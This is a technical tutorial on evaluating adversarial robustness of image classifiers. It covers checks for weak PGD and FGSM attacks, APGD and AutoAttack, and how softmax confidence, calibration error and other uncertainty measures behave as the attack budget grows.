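On Xu and colleagues' PGD scale, the steps add up to 20 times ε at level 1 and 75 times ε at level 5. If accuracy is lower at level 5, the cause may be the larger ball or the longer search, and the results don't show which. The longer search may make little difference in practice, since 100 steps could already be enough at level 1, but checking this would require a longer run at that level. Their FGSM scale varies only the budget, using the same five values, so it avoids this problem, although FGSM is a weak attack.

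The 200 steps in the last column are only an example. A sensible way to choose the number of steps is to raise it at the highest budget until accuracy stops falling, then use that number at every level. A level with ε = 0 should reproduce the clean accuracy, and random noise at each budget provides a control.

An image that fools the classifier at 2/255 also lies inside the 4/255 ball, so one run at each higher level can start from the best image found at the level below. An image misclassified at one level then stays misclassified at the levels above it. This gives the higher levels slightly more search, which is harmless if extra steps no longer change the results.

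### How an attack can be weaker than it looks

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) categorizes the ways gradient-based attacks fail and proposes six indicators that detect these failures automatically. Two of the failures were newly identified and affected many popular implementations. An experimenter can also find the common faults by hand, because each has a visible symptom.

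A saturated softmax makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish. A sign of this is that a large share of the gradient entries for correctly classified images are exactly zero. Dividing the logits by a constant, or switching to a loss that uses the logits directly, should then make the attack much stronger. On the defence that Croce and Hein used to demonstrate the effect, a cross-entropy attack reduced accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while a targeted version of their DLR loss reduced it to 41.16%.

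Very small logits also weaken the attack, and low confidence on every image is a sign of them. Schwinn and colleagues rescaled the logits of one model with this problem to a fixed range, and its accuracy under attack fell from 52.34% to 18.29%. Accuracy fell to 7.54% when they also replaced cross-entropy with a Euclidean distance and added noise to the outputs so that the attack tried more wrong classes.

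A gradient can also vanish because of where the attack starts. Xu and colleagues' attacks push an image's embedding, the list of numbers that the model's image encoder computes from it, away from the original embedding. They measure the distance by mean squared error. At the original image this distance is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is zero too. Their published pseudocode for FGSM and the basic iterative method starts at the original image and would never change it. Since they report accuracy losses for both attacks, either their code differed from the pseudocode or tiny rounding differences made the gradient nonzero. Their PGD attack avoids the problem by starting at a random point.

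Gradient masking is the general name for these situations, in which a model's gradients don't help an attacker find the adversarial examples that remain in the ball. The symptom is that an attack that doesn't use gradients beats one that does, even though the white-box attacker knows more. Croce and Hein's collection includes a CIFAR-10 defence with a clean accuracy of 79.28%. The fast adaptive boundary attack, which uses gradients, did not lower that accuracy, and a cross-entropy attack lowered it to 39.99%. Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses only the model's scores, lowered it to 20.44%.

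Defenders sometimes skip this test. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) shows that fixing one line of code breaks a defence called Sabre. It also includes the defenders' replies to items from Carlini and colleagues' checklist, where they say they left out gradient-free attacks and random noise because their threat model covered only gradient-based attacks. This reasoning is flawed because an attacker with the model's weights can also add random noise.

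A step size can be too small for the attack to cross the ε-ball in the available steps. Ten steps of 0.5/255 change a pixel value by at most 5/255, so an attack that starts at the original image can't reach a limit of 8/255. With a random start, a value may begin near the opposite limit and need to change by nearly 2ε. Signs of too small a step size are a loss that is still rising at the last step and a final perturbation with few entries at +ε or −ε.

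If a program applies ε after input normalisation, the real budget is usually smaller than the stated one, as in the earlier example where 8/255 shrank to 2/255. This can be detected by measuring the largest absolute difference between the original and altered images, with both on the 0-to-1 scale. The difference should never exceed ε, and after a full-length attack it should normally equal ε. The same test catches the mistake of copying "ε = 8" from a paper that uses the 0-to-255 scale without converting it.

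Some layers behave differently in training and in use. Dropout switches off random units during training. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's values using the average and spread of the current batch of images during training, and stored averages in use. If the program leaves either layer in training mode, the attack targets a different network from the one the experimenter means to test. Dropout then gives different logits each time the same image passes through the network, and batch normalisation makes an image's logits depend on the other images in its batch. Some defences add randomness on purpose, and Croce and Hein attacked these by averaging 20 gradients at the same point before each APGD step.

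Saving an altered image as an 8-bit file rounds each pixel value to the nearest brightness step. With ε = 8/255, values at the ends of their intervals don't change, because they are a whole number of steps from the original, but the others can move by up to half a step. Cutting off the fraction instead of rounding is worse, since a small numerical error can turn 108 into 107.9999, which is then saved as 107. A budget of 0.031 equals 7.905 steps, so rounding can move a value 8 steps from the original, which exceeds the budget. These errors can change the label or confidence score when the program reloads the file. Rounding is most likely to undo boundary attacks, because their images have barely crossed into the wrong class.

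### Four checks, in order

The first check is to plot the loss at every step for a few dozen images. The loss should rise steeply and then level off. A flat line from the start suggests vanishing gradients, and a zigzag suggests that the steps are too large. The plot needs to show the current loss as well as the best so far, because the best loss can't fall and would hide a zigzag.

The next task is to add steps and restarts until more of them no longer change the results. Grefenstette and colleagues kept doubling the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling, which took about 100 steps for their adversarially trained ensemble of four networks.

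Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, show what can go wrong with a short attack. They asked whether penalising large logits and adding noise to the training images could replace adversarial training. Under a margin-loss attack at 8/255, one of their CIFAR-10 models had the following accuracy:

| PGD steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 | 49.73% |
| 40 | 45.33% |
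| 100 | 42.36% |
| 400 | 41.58% |
| 1,000 | 40.94% |

Shafahi and colleagues call the decline slight, but it reverses their comparison with adversarial training. At 20 steps, their model was about three percentage points ahead of Mądry and colleagues' model, but they concede that theirs is less robust under the strongest attacks. Adding restarts would not have revealed the reversal, since going from one restart to nine lowered accuracy only from 52.3% to 49.86% with the cross-entropy loss.

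But an attack isn't necessarily strong just because its results level off as iterations are added. Croce and Hein found that the loss in PGD with a fixed step size stops improving after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, and such small steps don't give better results. An attack with 1,000 iterations may therefore be barely stronger than one with 50.

The third check compares PGD with FGSM. If FGSM's single step lowers accuracy more, the iterative attack is probably badly tuned, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020). Another of Shafahi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models had 33.89% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD but 2.04% under FGSM, with the same loss and budget. The model's true accuracy at that budget is therefore at most 2.04%, and the PGD estimate is far too high.

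Xu and colleagues' results show a similar reversal. On questions about scanned receipts, one model's accuracy fell from 34.8% on clean inputs to 12% under FGSM, but only to 24% under PGD. The cause is harder to identify here because moving an embedding further doesn't necessarily change the model's answer.

Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image. PGD may be stronger on average and still miss some images on which FGSM fools the classifier, and those images count as errors too. Sabre's defenders explained that their iterative attacks would have beaten the single-step ones if they had altered only correctly classified images. An attack avoids this problem if it keeps the best image found and counts the original as a candidate.

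Finally, remove the limit on ε. At ε = 1 the ball contains every possible image, including photographs of other classes, so any accuracy above zero means that the search has failed. Even at ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey image a single label, so its true accuracy on ten equally common classes can't exceed 10%. Shafahi and colleagues ran this check on the model from the table above (ε and step size in 255ths):

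| ε | Step size | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 30 | 14.48% |
| 60 | 2 | 40 | 9.02% |
| 100 | 3 | 50 | 2.07% |
| 150 | 4 | 50 | 0.22% |
| 150 | 4 | 100 | 0.13% |
| 255 | 2 | 200 | 0.00% |

The number of steps and the step size vary with ε, which is acceptable here because the check only tests whether accuracy can reach zero. The attack passes, yet at 8/255 the same model's accuracy fell by nearly nine percentage points when the number of steps increased from 20 to 1,000. The check therefore detects a broken attack but can miss a weak one. Shafahi and colleagues also took the result as evidence that their model's gradients were not obfuscated, but it is not enough to support that conclusion.

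### APGD and cycles

Choosing a step size by hand is difficult because large steps explore the ball well but overshoot the peaks of the loss. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the ball, and halves them when progress stalls, so the user chooses only the number of iterations.

In a run of 100 iterations, APGD reviews its progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 iterations. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

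- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous review raised the loss.
- The best loss has not improved since the previous review, and the step size was not halved at that review.

After each halving, the search resumes from the best image so far. APGD also adds momentum by combining 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move. With ε = 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255. If APGD halves it at each of the first three reviews, it falls to 2/255 after 57 iterations.

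Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of fixed-step PGD on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models, but the average gain was modest. APGD left an average accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 0.84 percentage points lower than the strongest fixed-step version, and 48.53% with the DLR loss, 1.94 points lower. Switching APGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered accuracy by 5.47 points, so changing the loss mattered more than adapting the step size.

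Doldo and colleagues write that plain PGD is often a stronger attack than APGD. On one CIFAR-10 model, they report 69.35% accuracy under APGD and 62.02% under PGD. Croce and Hein measured 61.74% on the same model with a single APGD run of 100 iterations, and Schwinn and colleagues measured 61.73%. Doldo and colleagues report using five restarts, which should have made APGD stronger, so a fault in their APGD runs seems more likely than a weakness in the method.

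Fixed-step PGD without momentum is deterministic once it has a starting point, so if it returns to an earlier image, it will repeat the same loop. Doldo and colleagues' program stores a short numerical fingerprint (a hash) of every perturbation and stops when one recurs. The measured accuracy is the same as in a full run.

The test of cycle detection covered 12 models trained for robustness, with a limit of 1,000 iterations per image and steps of ε/4. Cycle detection saved about 90% of the iterations on four of the five ImageNet models and 42% on the fifth. For one of these models, the number of iterations over the whole test set fell from 29.1 million to 2.7 million. The savings ranged from 46% to 96% on the three CIFAR-10 models. On the four CIFAR-100 models, the savings were more than 95% for two and less than 2% for the other two, where most runs did not enter a cycle within the limit.

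When an attack run enters a cycle, that run is finished, but another starting point might still succeed. When Doldo and colleagues restarted the attack after each cycle, accuracy fell by at most about a third of a percentage point on the seven CIFAR models they tried. An experimenter studying confidence can keep the cycle detection but drop the rule that stops the program at the first wrong label, provided the program returns the best image found.

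### AutoAttack

Since each attack has its own blind spots, Croce and Hein combined four of them into AutoAttack, with all settings fixed in advance:

- APGD with cross-entropy, in one untargeted run of 100 iterations.
- APGD with targeted DLR, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image.
- The fast adaptive boundary attack, aimed at the same nine classes.
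- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries to the model and no gradients.

An image counts as an error if any of the four attacks succeeds. Combining them helps because single attacks sometimes fail badly. On at least one model, accuracy under cross-entropy APGD was 89 percentage points higher than under the best of the four. The largest such gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for the boundary attack and less than 12 for targeted DLR. Square Attack was still worth including, since on all nine MNIST models it alone brought accuracy below the originally reported figure.

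Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models and measured lower accuracy than the original papers reported on 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points on 13 models and 30 points on eight. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, but that of another CIFAR-10 defence fell from 66.9% to 26.93%, and that of an MNIST defence from 64.25% to zero. On the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of an evaluation that used 180 restarts of 200 iterations each. Croce and Hein also tested nine randomised defences, and accuracy fell by more than 10 points on seven of them.

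Many of these defences had therefore looked strong only because the original attacks were weak. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, since a stronger attack may still exist, particularly one designed for the specific defence.

AutoAttack is less suitable for measuring confidence. Neither its boundary attack nor its DLR loss pushes towards a confident wrong answer, so the average confidence over AutoAttack's images depends partly on which of the four attacks produced each image. It makes more sense to use AutoAttack to check accuracy and a PGD attack with a fixed loss and number of steps to measure confidence.

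## How predictions and softmax confidence change as severity rises

Researchers usually plot accuracy against ε when they test a classifier at increasing attack severity. That plot doesn't show confidence. Two classifiers can both fall to zero accuracy while one gives its wrong answers an average confidence of 0.4 and the other 0.99.

### What to record at each budget

For each value of ε, an experimenter should record:

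- Accuracy over all images, and the attack success rate over the images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.
- The average probability of the true class.
- The average softmax confidence, which is the probability of whichever class comes first.
- The average softmax confidence of the right predictions and of the wrong predictions, with the number of images in each group.

When a prediction is correct, the softmax confidence equals the true-class probability. Once the attack changes the predicted label, the softmax confidence is the probability of a wrong class, and it can rise while the true-class probability falls. A claim that "confidence drops under attack" may therefore be true of the true-class probability but false of the softmax confidence.

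The next table follows 100 images through an attack on an invented standard model.

| ε | Accuracy | True-class probability | Confidence, right predictions | Confidence, wrong predictions | Confidence, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.957 |
| 0.5/255 | 60% | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.760 |
| 1/255 | 20% | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.820 |
| 2/255 | 2% | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.953 |
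| 8/255 | 0% | 0.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.000 |

Accuracy falls from 95% on clean images to 2% at a budget of ε = 2/255, but the average confidence over all images hardly changes. Someone monitoring only that average would notice the weakest attack but miss the one at 2/255. The average combines the confidence of right and wrong predictions, weighted by their shares. As ε rises, right predictions become rarer and less confident while wrong predictions become more common and more confident, and these changes can cancel.

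The separate averages also have a weakness, because images move from one group to the other. At 0.5/255, most of the 40 wrong predictions have only just flipped, and their low confidence reduces the group's average. At 2/255, the average for right predictions includes only two images. Following a fixed set of images from one budget to the next avoids both problems.

*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) sets a good example of record-keeping. For every network and budget, the researchers stored average confidences grouped by true class, by predicted class, and by whether the prediction was right. They also stored the confusion matrix, which counts how often the network assigned each label to images of each true class.

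### The course for a single image

The three-pixel classifier from the earlier example shows the whole curve exactly. Its true logit exceeds the other one by 1.0 on the original image, and the best attack lowers that difference by 9ε. The probability of the true class is therefore

p_true = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − 9ε)))

and the softmax confidence is the larger of p_true and 1 − p_true.

| ε | True logit minus other | Probability of true class | Label | Softmax confidence |
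|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.731 | right | 0.731 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.634 | right | 0.634 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.525 | right | 0.525 |
| 1/9 | 0.00 | 0.500 | tie | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | −0.80 | 0.310 | wrong | 0.690 |
| 2/9 | −1.00 | 0.269 | wrong | 0.731 |
| 0.4 | −2.60 | 0.069 | wrong | 0.931 |
| 0.6 | −4.00 | 0.018 | wrong | 0.982 |

As ε grows, the true-class probability keeps falling, while softmax confidence falls until the label flips at ε = 1/9 and then rises. At twice that ε, confidence in the wrong label equals the original confidence in the right one. This holds for any linear classifier with two classes, as long as the 0-to-1 limit on pixel values doesn't restrict the attack. If the starting margin is m and the attack lowers it by s per unit of ε, the label flips at ε = m/s and confidence returns to its original level at ε = 2m/s. In the example, confidence stops rising at ε = 0.6,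 where every pixel value has reached 0 or 1.

A defence that rejects predictions with confidence below 0.7 would accept this image up to ε = 0.017, reject it from there to ε = 0.205, and accept it again at every larger budget. A defender who tested the rule only at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2 would think it works.

With more than two classes, the top two still tie at the point where the prediction flips, so softmax confidence there is at most 0.5 and can be as low as 1/K with K classes. An image that the attack moves gradually from a confident right answer to a confident wrong one must therefore pass through low confidence. Images do so at different budgets, which is another reason the average over all images shows only a shallow dip.

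The range of severities over which confidence drops can be very short. Stutz and colleagues plotted the class probabilities along the line from an image to its attacked version and beyond, using the first ten test images of CIFAR-10 and of SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Their adversarially trained model usually changed its prediction somewhere on the line, sometimes within the attack's budget of 0.03 and sometimes beyond it, yet they describe its confidence as high throughout. Since confidence has to fall to 0.5 or less where the prediction changes, the drop must occupy a small part of the line. Attacks run at only a few budgets could miss it for a given image.

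### The first measurements

Goodfellow and colleagues published average confidences for attacked images in 2014. They used FGSM at one budget per dataset, so their results don't show how confidence changes as the budget grows. Several of the networks were built from maxout units, which output the largest of several linear functions of their inputs.

| Classifier | Dataset and ε | Error rate | Average confidence |
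|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (one linear layer) | MNIST, 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST, 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout, trained with ±ε noise on each pixel | MNIST, 0.25 | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Maxout, trained with uniform noise up to ε | MNIST, 0.25 | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Maxout, adversarially trained | MNIST, 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | MNIST, 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
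| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The averages for the adversarially trained network, the RBF network and the CIFAR-10 network cover only wrong predictions. The wording doesn't make clear whether the other averages do too, but this hardly matters at an error rate of 99.9%. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applies to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it is not equivalent to 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale.

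Softmax regression made more errors than the maxout network, but with much lower confidence. Error rate and confidence therefore belong in separate columns, even when both are high. Adding random noise during training made little difference to either.

The RBF network is the only one whose confidence fell sharply along with its accuracy. Its confidence averaged 60.6% on clean digits. It is confident only about images near a stored centre for each class, so moving an image away from that centre lowers its confidence. Its 1.2% average under attack would be impossible for a ten-class softmax, whose top class always has at least 10%, so the network must score each class separately. Goodfellow and colleagues counted this as a kind of natural immunity, since the network has low confidence when the attack fools it. But it was too simple to classify well, and when they trained deeper versions, every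 one that resisted attack had a high error rate even on its training images.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also plots the ten logits of a trained maxout network as one image of a 4 moves along the FGSM direction. The plot shows the same pattern as the three-pixel example: the logits are nearly piecewise linear in ε, the wrong label stays the same over a wide range of ε, and the predictions become more extreme as ε grows.

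### Curves for 6,466 networks

Jung and colleagues provide a much broader set of curves. They attacked every distinct network in NAS-Bench-201, a benchmark for programs that search for good network designs. Each network repeats a small block with six connections, and each connection carries one of five operations. That gives 15,625 combinations, of which 6,466 are distinct. They attacked versions of these networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced ImageNet with 120 classes. All were standard models, with random flips and crops as the only changes to their training images.

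Accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls sharply even at very small attack budgets. Networks that a local search program picked for their clean accuracy averaged 94.65% on clean images. At a budget of 1/255, a single brightness step, their average fell to 63.95% under FGSM, 41.17% under PGD and 18.74% under APGD. No network in the benchmark exceeded 54.02% under APGD at that budget. For such networks, most of the drop in accuracy occurs below 2/255.

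Jung and colleagues plotted average confidence under FGSM at budgets (ε) from 0.1/255 upwards. As ε rose, the probability of the true class fell (they show this for one class), and so did confidence in correct predictions. Confidence in wrong predictions rose at first, then fell beyond a certain budget.

Jung and colleagues do not explain this drop, which is absent from the three-pixel example. The most likely cause is that FGSM overshoots. Suppose that in an invented two-class network, the wrong logit starts 3 below the true one. As the image moves along the FGSM direction, the wrong logit gains 2 on the true logit for each brightness step up to 4/255, then loses 0.75 per step.

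| Distance along the FGSM direction | Wrong logit minus true | Softmax confidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 | 0.953 | right |
| 2/255 | 1.0 | 0.731 | wrong |
| 4/255 | 5.0 | 0.993 | wrong |
| 8/255 | 2.0 | 0.881 | wrong |

FGSM always moves the full distance ε, so at 8/255 it produces the image in the last row, even though a better one lies halfway along the same line. PGD recalculates the slopes when it reaches 4/255. They show that going further in the same direction would reduce the loss, so PGD can turn in another direction. In this network, PGD at 8/255 would reach a confidence of at least 0.993 if one of its steps landed on the peak and the program returned the best image found.

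A general argument supports this explanation. Since larger balls contain smaller ones, the highest wrong-class probability inside the ball can't fall as ε rises. If the measured confidence falls for a fixed set of images, the attack must have missed points with higher wrong-class confidence or optimized for something else. But the set of images behind Jung and colleagues' curve changes with ε. At every budget, newly misclassified images join the misclassified group and lower its average confidence, which could account for part of the drop.

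At the largest FGSM budget in their list, 255/255, the attack sets every pixel value to 0 or 1 according to the sign of its slope (except where the slope is exactly zero). Nothing visible remains of the original photograph, so the confidence score describes the network's response to patterned noise. Networks can also assign high confidence to noise. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave their MNIST maxout network random noise, it assigned some digit a probability above 0.5 in 98.35% of cases, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Whether confidence drops at very large budgets therefore depends on the network as well as the attack.

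When the FGSM curve turns down, an experimenter can test for overshooting by trying a few shorter steps in the same direction. If one of them gives higher confidence in the wrong class, the original step was too long.

### PGD and newer models

The evidence suggests that confidence keeps rising under PGD. Grabinski and colleagues compared 71 robust models with standard counterparts and found that, under PGD, the standard CIFAR models were more confident on average in their wrong predictions than in their right ones.

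Kalita and Singh, who reported the AUROC of 0.37 at 2/255 cited earlier, also measured AUROC for clean versus attacked images at two larger budgets. They attacked 14 standard CIFAR-10 networks with ten steps of PGD from a random start.

| ε | AUROC | Share of pairs in which the attacked image has higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.370 | 63% |
| 4/255 | 0.105 | 89.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.023 | 97.7% |

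The clean images in these pairs have the same confidence at every budget, so the decline in AUROC means that the confidence of the attacked images rose. It kept rising after accuracy had fallen almost to zero. On four of the networks, Kalita and Singh also ran a 20-step attack, which changed the prediction for 98% of images at 4/255 and for all of them at 8/255. An experimenter who stops raising the budget when accuracy reaches zero would miss the last part of the confidence curve.

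All 14 networks were convolutional. Kalita and Singh also tested three vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another, but for this purpose they used only unattacked images. The formulas for softmax and cross-entropy are the same for every architecture, so a transformer will probably follow the same course. How quickly its confidence rises depends on its slopes and the scale of its logits, both of which have to be measured.

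CLIP converts an image and a short text description of each class into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and chooses the class whose embedding is most similar to the image's. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports that attacks reduce both CLIP's accuracy and its uncertainty, leaving it over-confident. The similarities are cosines, so they can't exceed 1, but CLIP multiplies them by about 100 before the softmax. A lead of 0.1 in similarity therefore becomes a logit margin of 10, which is enough for near-certainty when there are only a few other classes.

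*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) measures CLIP's accuracy at unusually large perturbation budgets. Under ten-step PGD, the accuracy of all the earlier defences it compared kept collapsing between 16/255 and 24/255. The new test-time defence was nearly as accurate at 32/255 as at 16/255, and at 32/255 it beat the best earlier defence by 54.12 percentage points. Accuracy that barely changes when the budget doubles is a reason to check whether the attack was too weak, and in particular whether its gradients took the defence into account.

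A single example is little evidence of how predictions and confidence change with severity. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) shows a handwritten digit that a network labelled as a 1 with confidence 0.7069 after an FGSM step of 0.15, and describes the network as confidently wrong. But a score of 0.71 is consistent with an image that has only just crossed the decision boundary. The network's confidence on the clean image and at a larger perturbation budget would be more informative.

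### When wrong answers have low confidence

Some attacks and models depart from the usual pattern, most often because the attack never goes far past the decision boundary. Boundary attacks stop near the point where the top two classes tie, so confidence is at most about 0.5. In the Carlini and Wagner attack, κ sets how far past the tie the image goes. With two classes, confidence is 0.5 at κ = 0 and 0.993 at κ = 5. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020) also describes attacks that change the image more to reach higher confidence.

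The errors from such minimal attacks are also easy to reverse. Dziedzic and Krishnan tuned PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack to keep the changes small, and the attacks reduced the accuracy of their undefended networks to 0%. Adding random noise to the attacked images, or compressing them, restored accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. Attackers who knew about this defense could counter it by moving the images further past the boundary.

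Early stopping has a similar effect on the curve. Suppose an attacker starts at the original three-pixel image and takes steps of 0.06, each of which lowers the margin by 0.54. After two steps, the true label's logit is 0.08 below the other, and the wrong label has a confidence of 0.52. An attack that stops there gives 0.52 for every budget from 0.12 upwards, while the full attack reaches 0.931 at ε = 0.4. The early-stopping curve is nearly flat because the final confidence depends on the step size instead of ε.

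Low-confidence errors are useful to an attacker who knows that the defender looks for suspiciously high scores. Such errors had evaded several earlier detectors, so *Identifying Untrustworthy Predictions in Neural Networks by Geometric Gradient Analysis* (2021) tested its detector against attacks that produce low-confidence errors as well as PGD attacks that produce high-confidence ones.

Targeted attacks need a larger budget to reach high confidence if the target is an unlikely class. In the cat example, the logits are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox, so an attack has to close a gap of 2 to reach dog and 3 to reach fox. If each brightness step closes either gap by 1, dog leads at budgets above 2/255 and fox only above 3/255. At 4/255, an attack targeting dog puts it ahead of cat by 2, for a confidence of 0.88, and an attack targeting fox puts it ahead by 1, for a confidence of 0.73, if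 the third class is negligible. With a large enough budget, the attack on the unlikely class also ends in high confidence, because its objective is to maximize the target's probability. A similar delay may affect the PGD results of Jung and colleagues, whose PGD formula targets the least likely class.

The number of classes matters because every rival takes a share of the probability. If one class leads each of its K − 1 rivals by a margin m, its softmax confidence is

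1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−m))

| Classes | Confidence at m = 5 | Margin needed for a confidence of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.993 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.943 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.129 | 9.1 |

For a given margin between the top two logits, confidence is lowest when all the classes below the top one have equal logits. In a real model with 1,000 classes, most of these have very low logits, and a few similar classes, such as related dog breeds, share the remaining probability. Still, an attack may need a larger margin to produce a confident error on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and confidences from the two datasets are not directly comparable.

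Finally, some architectures limit the logits. Grabinski and colleagues found two standard models with much lower confidence than the rest, in both right and wrong predictions. One is an ensemble of three networks. The other normalises its features and last-layer weights, so its logits are cosines. Unless these are rescaled, a ten-class softmax can't give any class a confidence above 0.45, whatever the attack does. Both models were still comparatively confident in their wrong predictions, so the low scores didn't make their errors easier to recognise.

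### Why calibration error misleads here

It is tempting to summarise the whole curve by the expected calibration error (ECE) at each budget. ECE depends on both confidence and accuracy, though, and under a strong attack the change in accuracy dominates. Let o be the average confidence of the wrong predictions, and let u be the average shortfall from 1 of the right ones. Then

average confidence − accuracy = o · (share wrong) − u · (share right)

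and, as Grabinski and colleagues note, ECE is at least as large as the absolute value of this difference. In the invented ladder at the start of this section, the difference is 0.01 on clean images and 0.93 at 2/255, although the average confidence is almost identical. A reader who saw only the ECE might conclude that the attack had raised the model's confidence.

At zero accuracy, ECE equals the average confidence, so it depends heavily on how the attack ends. Suppose a boundary attack leaves a model with an average confidence of 0.47 and PGD leaves the same model with 0.99, both with no correct answers. The ECE is then 0.47 under the boundary attack and 0.99 under PGD, but the lower value doesn't mean the model has become better calibrated, since its weights are the same in both cases.

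The lowest possible ECE at zero accuracy is 1/K, which is 0.1 for ten classes and 0.001 for 1,000. A model could therefore score very well under attack by giving every image the same tiny confidence. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) found a similar result with a related measure of miscalibration. Among several models attacked with PGD at budgets from 0.02 to 0.1, the one with the best score had been trained to minimise its confidence on attacked images, regardless of its accuracy.

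Published ECE values can also be hard to interpret. The average ECE of the standard CIFAR-10 models that Grabinski and colleagues tested was 0.674 on clean images and appeared almost unchanged under PGD, at 0.681. The clean figure can't be the usual average gap between confidence and accuracy for accurate, confident models, because a model that gets 95% of images right with confidence near 1 has an ECE of about 0.05. Grabinski and colleagues define ECE with an adjustable exponent, and a high exponent may explain the figure because it gives more weight to the largest gaps.

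Mixing clean and attacked images avoids the low accuracies at which ECE is hard to interpret, but the result depends on the share of attacked images. If half of the images come from the first row of the invented ladder and half from the 2/255 row, average confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.47. If only one image in 100 comes from the 2/255 row, the difference is 0.016.

For someone who acts only on predictions that meet a confidence threshold, the share of all images that are both misclassified and meet that threshold is more useful. If 90 of 100 attacked images are misclassified with a confidence of at least 0.9, a user with a threshold of 0.9 will act on all 90 errors.

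## Comparing confidence measures under attack, and why some fail

A system can report measures other than softmax confidence alongside a label. Under a full PGD attack, the usual alternatives that use only the logits tend to fail in the same way as softmax confidence, while some that use other information remain largely useful. Whether a measure fails depends mostly on whether optimizing the attack's loss also changes the quantity being measured.

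### Measures that use only the logits

Besides softmax confidence and the logit margin, three common measures need one pass through the network and nothing beyond its logits z and probabilities p:

- Entropy is −Σ_k p_k ln p_k. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely, so high entropy means low confidence.
- The maximum logit is the largest z_k.
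- Energy is −ln Σ_k exp(z_k). The sum is the denominator of the softmax formula, and its logarithm is called the log-sum-exp. Low energy means high confidence.

Adding 10 to every logit leaves softmax confidence, the logit margin and entropy unchanged, but it raises the maximum logit by 10 and lowers the energy by 10. These last two measures therefore contain information that softmax discards. We can check whether that information helps using the cat photograph from the earlier examples, whose logits for cat, dog and fox are (4, 2, 1) before the attack, (3.2, 3.2, 1) at the tie and (2, 5, 1) at the end.

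| Measure | Before the attack | At the tie | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Logit margin | 2.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Entropy | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| Maximum logit | 4.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Energy | −4.17 | −3.95 | −5.07 |

All five measures indicate less confidence at the tie than before the attack, and more afterwards, so switching between them doesn't help on this image.

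### Measures that need more than the logits

An ensemble is a set of separately trained networks whose probabilities are averaged. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network: dropout stays switched on after training, the image passes through the network T times, and each pass uses a different random set of units. Both methods give T probability lists p_1, …, p_T with average p̄. The entropy of p̄ measures the total uncertainty, and the part due to disagreement is

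mutual information = entropy(p̄) − (1/T) Σ_t entropy(p_t).

Suppose one pass gives cat 0.9 and dog 0.1, and another gives the reverse. The average is 0.5 for each, with an entropy of 0.69. Each pass alone has an entropy of 0.33, so the mutual information is 0.37. If both passes had given 0.5 and 0.5, the average would be the same and the mutual information would be zero. Researchers call uncertainty from disagreement epistemic, and uncertainty that remains within each pass aleatoric. Some measure the two parts with variances instead of entropies:

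epistemic = average over passes and classes of (p_tk − p̄_k)²

aleatoric = average over passes and classes of p_tk (1 − p_tk)

Distance measures use the network's features, usually the list of numbers h that the second-to-last layer produces. The Mahalanobis distance compares h with the average features μ_c of the training images in each class:

distance = min over classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

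Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the features within classes, so a deviation adds more to the distance in a direction where training images vary little. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and an unrelated feature has one of 10, a deviation of 3 in the first adds 9 to the distance, while the same deviation in the second adds 0.09. A nearest-neighbour measure uses the distance from h to its k-th closest training image instead of the distance to class averages.

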